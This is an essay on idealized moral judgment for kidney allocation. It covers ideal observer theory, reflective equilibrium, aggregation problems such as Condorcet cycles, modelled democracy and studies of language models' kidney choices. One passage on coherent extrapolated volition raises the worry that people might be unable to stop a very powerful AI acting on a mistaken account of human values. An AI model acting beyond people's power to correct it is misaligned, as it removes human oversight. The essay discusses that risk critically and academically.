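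Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can fall back on the more cautious claim that the informed judgment is at least more in line with the person's "real values". This requires no moral truth independent of the person, but she must have had those values before the researchers began. That is plausible for someone who has always thought that children should come first, but less plausible for some of the participants Keswani and colleagues interviewed, who seemed to work out what they thought as they went along. If the questions help create the values, Enoch can ask why these questions and corrections should have more authority than others.

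Sobel thinks idealization makes sense even if a person's desires determine what is good for her. People can have false beliefs about the things they want, like a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Information gives her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavors, but they do not need to know in advance which flavor she likes best. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

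If Sobel is right, people who reject independent moral truths can still accept some of AID's corrections. Telling a surgeon about a patient's prognosis gives her a better idea of what she is choosing, and varying the order of the questions is much like varying the order of the flavors. Correcting for bias is harder to justify this way, because a surgeon who favors patients of her own religion may understand exactly what she is doing. The case for correcting her has to rest on her own belief, or other people's, that religion should not count.

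In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe draws on Adam Smith to offer another answer to Enoch. People want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so when they notice that those who judge them are sometimes misinformed or have a stake in the matter, they imagine a fair and informed spectator instead. The ideal therefore comes from their own experience, which is close to what Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say about the standards behind AID. But Ben-Moshe recognizes that a spectator formed in a slaveholding society might consider only the interests of slaveholders, so he adds a second stage in which the spectator must consider everyone an act affects.

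AID has no such stage. It treats racial preference as a bias because its respondents did. In a society where most respondents thought race should count, the same surveys would lead AID to treat race as morally relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say researchers could exclude such features on other grounds. In that society they would have to, and they could then no longer claim to be only helping people apply their own standards.

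### Full information and smaller corrections

Some philosophers doubt that idealized judgments have authority even over a person's own good. In the theories they criticize, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you fully understood every life open to you. In 1995, Connie Rosati made two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review of her paper.

Her first objection is that you may not care what your fully informed self wants. That self would need empathy to understand how much it hurts your friends when you list their faults. If you have no empathy, you may not care about that self's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

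She also doubts that such a self is possible. Someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Fully appreciating each life requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one sort of person to the other that it would have no personality of its own with which to choose. Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to serious problems, not that one is impossible.

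David Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that the approach is unworkable. As the writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, some experiences give you information you cannot get any other way, so the adviser would have to live each possible life. If it remembered the earlier lives, it would not experience the later ones as you would. For example, a plain life feels different to someone who remembers a luxurious one. If it forgot each life before starting the next, it would judge them at different times with different knowledge, and its verdicts could conflict. Gwern replies that the argument depends on assuming that the adviser must never make a mistake.

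These objections mostly do not apply to AID. A surgeon who compares two patients on half a dozen features does not need to live either patient's life, and nobody claims that the model of her judgment is infallible. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These are close to the conditions AID is meant to simulate.

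Part of Sobel's argument still applies. A surgeon may know the survival figures for dialysis without knowing what years of dialysis are like, and respondents who have never been ill know even less. Reading a page of information would not teach them this, and tests of factual knowledge would not show that they lack it. If the experience matters to who should get the kidney, AID's experiments cannot fully inform respondents.

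Rosati's worry about whether people would care also applies in part. A surgeon has little reason to reject a judgment that differs from hers only because it accounts for a prognosis she had not read. But she may hold ideals that conflict with her present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's objection that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, and replies that ideals can be part of those motives. A model trained on a surgeon's choices will learn an ideal only if that ideal affects her choices. If she wishes she were less harsh toward patients who drank, but still chooses against them every time, the model will learn the harshness. Researchers would have to ask her separately whether drinking ought to count.

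### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a different way for moral judgments to gain authority, in which people revise their own views until they reach what he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from her considered judgments, which exclude any she made while upset, unsure or likely to gain from the answer. She compares the remaining judgments with the principles she accepts. Where they conflict, she changes one or the other until they fit together.

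Suppose our surgeon believes that past behavior should not affect medical care, but keeps choosing against patients who drank. She could give up the principle, change her choices, or decide that only drinking after the diagnosis should count against a patient. If she makes her judgments fit the principles of the moral outlook she already has, she reaches what philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. Wide reflective equilibrium, as Giubilini and Savulescu describe it, also requires her to weigh different moral outlooks against one another. She would have to consider, for instance, whether a lottery would be fairer than any ranking of patients, and she might abandon the view she started with.

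Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's 2021 paper on AID does not mention reflective equilibrium. It cites Rawls only for the veil of ignorance, the idea of hiding facts that could bias people's choices, so any link to reflective equilibrium is an interpretation of their method. Both approaches rely on judgments people make under good conditions, and both treat inconsistency as something to remove. However, Rawls sets aside judgments made with hesitation, while AID needs the close calls. AID's experiments on inconsistency also check mainly whether people give the same answer to the same question, so our surgeon could pass perfectly while contradicting her own principle about past behavior.

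None of AID's seven steps has a person state a principle, see where it conflicts with her choices and decide which of the two to change. The researchers adjust the model instead. The omission matters for authority because someone who has revised her own views can usually say why she holds them. O'Neill and colleagues worry that artificial ethics assistants will lead people to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons, as a surgeon would if she changed her mind only because the model disagreed with her.

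AID could still be a useful starting point. If the model shows that drinking was the deciding factor, the surgeon can ask herself whether it should have been. That might bring her closer to reflective equilibrium, although she, rather than the model, would be doing the reflecting. Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee good values either, since a cruel outlook can be perfectly consistent. Wide reflective equilibrium at least requires people to consider alternatives to their outlook, and AID has no such requirement.

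### Two similar proposals

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor is software that tells people which option best fits their own principles. A user who cares about animal welfare might ask it to find a restaurant. She could state her principles, let the software infer them from her answers to questions, or choose a ready-made set, such as a Catholic one. The software mainly corrects for her ignorance and for mistakes in applying her principles. It gathers facts she has no time to find and applies the principles consistently. AID would also correct the judgments it learns from. Giubilini and Savulescu say more about revising principles, because they expect some of the advice to be hard to accept. If the software tells a utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian. They regard such changes as steps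 toward narrow or wide reflective equilibrium. They also propose basic moral filters, which would stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. The filters offer some protection against bad values, but somebody has to choose them, which is the objection Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg raise against top-down systems. More recently, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* presents a version that combines several language models and draws on reflective equilibrium.

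In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a far more ambitious idealization called coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. A very powerful AI would work this out and adopt it as its goal. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that ideal advisor theories usually try to say what is good, while Yudkowsky is looking for a workable approximation to it. On that reading, he can give Enoch the same reply that defenders of AID can. But Rosati's question about why we should care what idealized people want is harder for him to answer, because he extrapolates much further than AID does, and people who had become more like their ideals and spent longer growing up together might well have different values. Mistakes would also matter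 more, since a surgeon can overrule AID's prediction about a single kidney, but people might not be able to stop a very powerful AI that acted on a mistaken account of what humanity wants.

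## Whose judgments count, and what to do when people still disagree

Researchers have to decide whose judgments to collect before they can correct them. If a surgeon wants a check on her own decisions, they collect her judgments. A hospital writing a transplant policy could ask surgeons, patients, donors or the public, and these groups may want different things. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg planned to survey the general public as well as doctors and hospital administrators.

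"Artificial Improved Democracy" gives several reasons for including the public's judgments. People pay for public hospitals, which gives them some right to have their values represented. Experts sometimes learn from the public, and patients who help plan services can spot problems early. A hospital that ignores public values may also lose public support.

These reasons favor different people. Paying for a hospital is a reason to ask taxpayers, while experience of its services is a reason to ask patients, some of whom know what years of dialysis are like. But a 65-year-old on the waiting list stands to benefit from a policy that ignores age. In principle, AID could use what she knows and correct for her self-interest. To do that, researchers would have to work out whether her knowledge or her self-interest explains her view that age should not count, and she may not know herself.

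Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that basing an AI's ethics on society's views requires three choices: whose views count (which he calls standing), how to find out their views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designers have to make these choices at the start and cannot leave them to a survey, because they would first have to decide who takes it. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Children are a hard case, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and elections exclude them. Some children also need kidneys, and adults would have to speak for them.

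Baum concludes that relying on society's views has less of an advantage over choosing an ethical principle than people suppose, because the designers shape the result either way. This is a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, whose main complaint about top-down systems is that somebody has to choose the principles. They could reply that choosing respondents does much less to determine the result than choosing principles does. For example, a team that decides to survey patients does not know in advance how the patients will weigh age against waiting time.

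### Choosing the features

When researchers choose which features to list as morally relevant, they settle some disputes before the survey can measure them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect to end up with three lists, of relevant, irrelevant and controversial features. The hard choices are about the controversial ones, such as criminal records and dependents. If researchers leave out criminal records, they get zero weight in everyone's model, even for respondents who think they are important. If researchers include them, each person's model can still give them zero weight, but a combined model cannot satisfy both sides.

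Suppose 60 of 100 people give dependents no weight and the other 40 give each dependent a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.4, so a combined model would favor parents even though most respondents think dependents should not count. If the researchers instead held a majority vote on which features to include, they would drop this one. Whether parents get priority therefore depends on which procedure the researchers choose.

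Using the list can also make a hospital's decisions very different from current practice. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. Many of their respondents also wanted transplant centers to consider a patient's dependents, violent crimes and any misbehavior that caused the kidney disease.

### Disagreement among informed people

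Some disputes about these features would probably disappear if everyone had the facts. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt argued that others might not. Firth's theory requires all ideal observers to react in the same way, but Brandt thought that two people could be informed, impartial and consistent and still react differently. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, where adults saw little wrong in children's rough games that often injured captured birds. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, and did not find one. An outsider can easily miss such a belief, so the example is not conclusive. But two surgeons could agree on every fact about two patients and still disagree about whom to treat first, because one cares most about years of life gained and the other about who has waited longest. None of AID's four corrections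 would give either surgeon a reason to change her mind.

AID could keep a separate model for each person. A surgeon needs only her own model to check her judgment, but if surgeons disagree, a patient's chance of getting a kidney will depend on who is on call.

Researchers could instead report how opinion divides. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that a doctor might like to know how many people in the hospital or the public would disagree with her, and the models could also show which features explain the disagreement. If the split were 55 to 45, she would know that the case is contested, which she could not learn from a single verdict. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly recommend using AI summaries of collective opinion as "compasses" that help people find a direction. They oppose using them to make binding decisions, because they think there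 is no single correct account of what a people wants. However, a national waiting list needs a rule for allocating kidneys, and a combined model is attractive because it could provide one.

### Three patients and no winner

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that individual models can be combined in several ways and that it is unclear which is best. An invented example with only three patients shows the difficulty.

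| Patient | Age | Years on the waiting list | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose 100 respondents favor the youngest patient, 100 favor the one who has waited longest, and 100 favor the one with the most children. The first group ranks the patients A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Every respondent is consistent, and none need be ignorant or biased. But 200 of the 300 prefer A to B, 200 prefer B to C, and 200 prefer C to A. Whoever gets the kidney, two thirds of the respondents would rather have given it to one particular other patient. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

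This cycle doesn't show up in the scores from a Bradley-Terry model, which are set so that each patient's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Patient A wins 200 choices against B and 100 against C, for a total of 300, and B and C also win 300 each. Equal scores predict 150 wins in each pairing, which also gives each patient 300. The model therefore gives all three patients the same score, as it would if all 300 people were indifferent and had flipped coins. If patient C then received a kidney elsewhere, the scores would still show a tie between A and B, although two thirds of respondents prefer A. Researchers can find the cycle only by looking at the results for each pairing.

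### Averaging and minorities

One way to avoid cycles is to average the weights people give each feature, because a single set of weights always produces a ranking, though it may include ties. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They used answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a car with failed brakes should spare.

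Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. They imagined a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group agreeing, and treated each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average arrow lies between them, and on these assumptions

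share of disputes the minority wins = (angle between majority and average) / (angle between majority and minority)

For a minority of 30 percent whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the share is 23 / 90, or about 26 percent. At 150 degrees, the share falls to about 13 percent. The minority therefore gets less than its proportionate share even when everyone answers honestly, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most.

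If people can misreport their views, the majority can gain even more by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups settle on fixed strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Respondents to an anonymous survey have little reason to misreport, but they would have a reason to if a hospital announced that their answers would set its policy.

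If everyone answers honestly, averaging still serves this minority better than a majority vote on each case, which it would always lose. Following the model of one randomly chosen respondent would give the minority a proportionate share of influence, and nobody would gain by lying. But Feffer and colleagues think this method has serious shortcomings, and few patients would want to depend on the views of a randomly chosen stranger. Averaging Bradley-Terry models also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because their models have larger weights. Scaling each person's vector of weights to the same length avoids this.

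### Is this democracy?

Even if AID combined judgments fairly, it might leave out something that makes democracy valuable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a digital proxy that would learn your political views, track every issue on the ballot and vote for you. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue against replacing participation with such predictions. Some of the value of taking part does not depend on the result, so even an accurate proxy could not provide it. Where people disagree deeply, those who lose also need a fair and transparent procedure to accept the outcome.

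Suppose a patient is passed over for a kidney under rules that the public voted for. She can see how the vote went and campaign for another. If the rules came from a model of what voters would think with better information, she would have to trust the researchers' account of the mistakes in people's judgments, including her own. AID's models are easier to inspect than a language model, which answers part of this objection, but she still couldn't vote on the rules.

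In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers an AI that makes better decisions than any group of people. Epistocracy means rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, and he argues that the most popular objections to it do not apply when the ruler is an AI. He objects instead that epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement. A country that argued for years about how to allocate organs and arrived at fair rules would have achieved something that a country given the same rules by an AI would not. This objection has little force against AID if the public debates and adopts the rules itself. It also implies that some worse decisions are worth accepting for the sake of the achievement, which would be hard to justify to someone who needs a kidney.

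Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, defends letting predictions of informed opinion decide elections. Everyone could still take part, by being interviewed about their political preferences, knowledge of politics and background. A statistical model would estimate what each person would prefer if they had a perfect knowledge score and the same background, and the totals would decide the election. He tried this on a British survey of 2,194 people. Reported support for staying in the European Union was 49.4 percent, and the model's estimate of informed support was 54.5 percent. Two other versions of the model gave 51.9 and 55.7 percent. All three estimates showed a majority for staying, but in a closer contest the choice of model could decide the winner.

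Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people's informed preferences are their real ones. He imagines someone who supports cutting immigration because she thinks it will help the economy, and then learns that it will not. She will regret her choice in a way she does not regret a stranger's identical choice. He takes this to show that she acted against what she really preferred. But people also regret choices that expressed their preferences at the time, so her regret is weak evidence of what she preferred before she learned the facts.

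He also thinks people would feel heard, because a long interview engages them more deeply than a ballot. They might feel less heard if they learned that the model had moved their vote toward the other side. He does not try to remove disagreements about who deserves what, because a model without those disagreements might no longer describe the same people.

Ahlstrom-Vij's method compares better- and worse-informed people with similar backgrounds, and he accepts that any such measure may have unknown biases. AID's experiments would better isolate the effect of information, because researchers would provide the information and see who changed their minds. Ahlstrom-Vij presents his proposal as worth investigating and does not claim that anyone should adopt it yet.

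Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could reply that these objections don't apply because AID only advises. "The doctor still has to decide," they write. But they also say that public policies can be "based on these idealized views", although they expect this to be controversial. The two statements are compatible only if someone with authority can reject the model's prediction before it becomes policy. Suppose most voters want criminal records to count, and the model predicts that they wouldn't if they were better informed. A legislature that debates the prediction and then votes is treating it as advice, but an agency that adopts it as the public's improved view is overruling the public. Software can also remove the doctor's decision, as the simulated kidney exchange did when it used survey scores to break ties.

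A hospital that wanted informed judgments from real people could hold a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, a representative sample answers questions, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups and answers again. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that a couple of days can make anyone properly informed. Still, the participants revise their judgments themselves, and researchers could use their final answers to check some of AID's predictions.

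### Can a language model stand in for the public?

Surveys and deliberative polls take time, so a hospital might be tempted to ask a general-purpose language model instead. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on kidney cases from earlier studies, including those by Freedman, Boerstler and their colleagues. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

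When one patient was better on every feature, the models nearly always agreed with people. They often disagreed with people on the controversial cases, where most models sometimes favored the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred the patient with fewer.

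The models' answers also understated how much people disagree. Across 14 simpler cases, about 17 percent of people's answers favored the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's answers when Dickerson and colleagues put the cases to it 60 times. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because asking one model 60 times is not like asking 60 people. But a hospital that relied on the model would see near-unanimity on cases that divide the public. When flipping a coin was an option, the models rarely chose it, while people chose it much more often.

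Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as the 78 percent from a simple decision tree given the same data. When a coin flip was a third option, the models predicted it more often after training, but usually when the person had chosen something else. They also missed more than three quarters of the coin flips people did choose.

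These results suggest that a language model is no substitute for asking the stakeholders, and that once researchers have asked them, a simpler model may predict their answers just as well. Dickerson and colleagues measured raw judgments, so where a model's answers differed from the public's, the model's could still be better, but they would not represent the public's views.

### Deference and loss of skill

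Even good advice could leave doctors worse at judging for themselves, a danger that Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, call moral deskilling. They cite research suggesting that people who constantly use GPS become worse at finding their way, which counts against Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's favorable comparison of AID to GPS. They also think that losing moral skills would be worse, because moral skills, unlike map reading, are valuable in themselves.

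Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that people can minimize these dangers and that the benefit of fewer moral mistakes outweighs them. Their reply is plausible for a surgeon who would otherwise decide half asleep, but nobody has measured either the benefit or the loss.

The effect may depend on how the system presents its advice. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser from being inspired by one to work something out, and they favor advisers that ask questions. AID could tell the surgeon that her corrected judgment favors patient B, or it could point out that her answers give a lot of weight to past drinking and ask whether she stands by that.

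The team has tested whether people are swayed by what they think an AI has found out about them. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people random statements about their own values and told them the statements came from an AI. In the first study, 91 people made ten choices about who should get a kidney, read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and then made the same choices again. The statements had no detectable effect.

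In the second study, 322 people filled in a questionnaire, and most of them read a statement before making any choices. Those who read nothing chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 45 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those whom the supposed AI had described as caring more about life expectancy. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Statements about dependents had no clear effect. Chan and colleagues also report that people reacted differently when they thought the assessment came from human experts.

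This is weak evidence that people defer to an AI, and the statements described people's values without recommending a patient. Still, the contrast between the studies suggests that the surgeon, like the committee in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, should record her own choice before she sees the prediction. This would also help keep the model's predictions from influencing the answers researchers later use to train it. If they do influence her answers, the model will appear to predict her independent judgments more accurately than it does.
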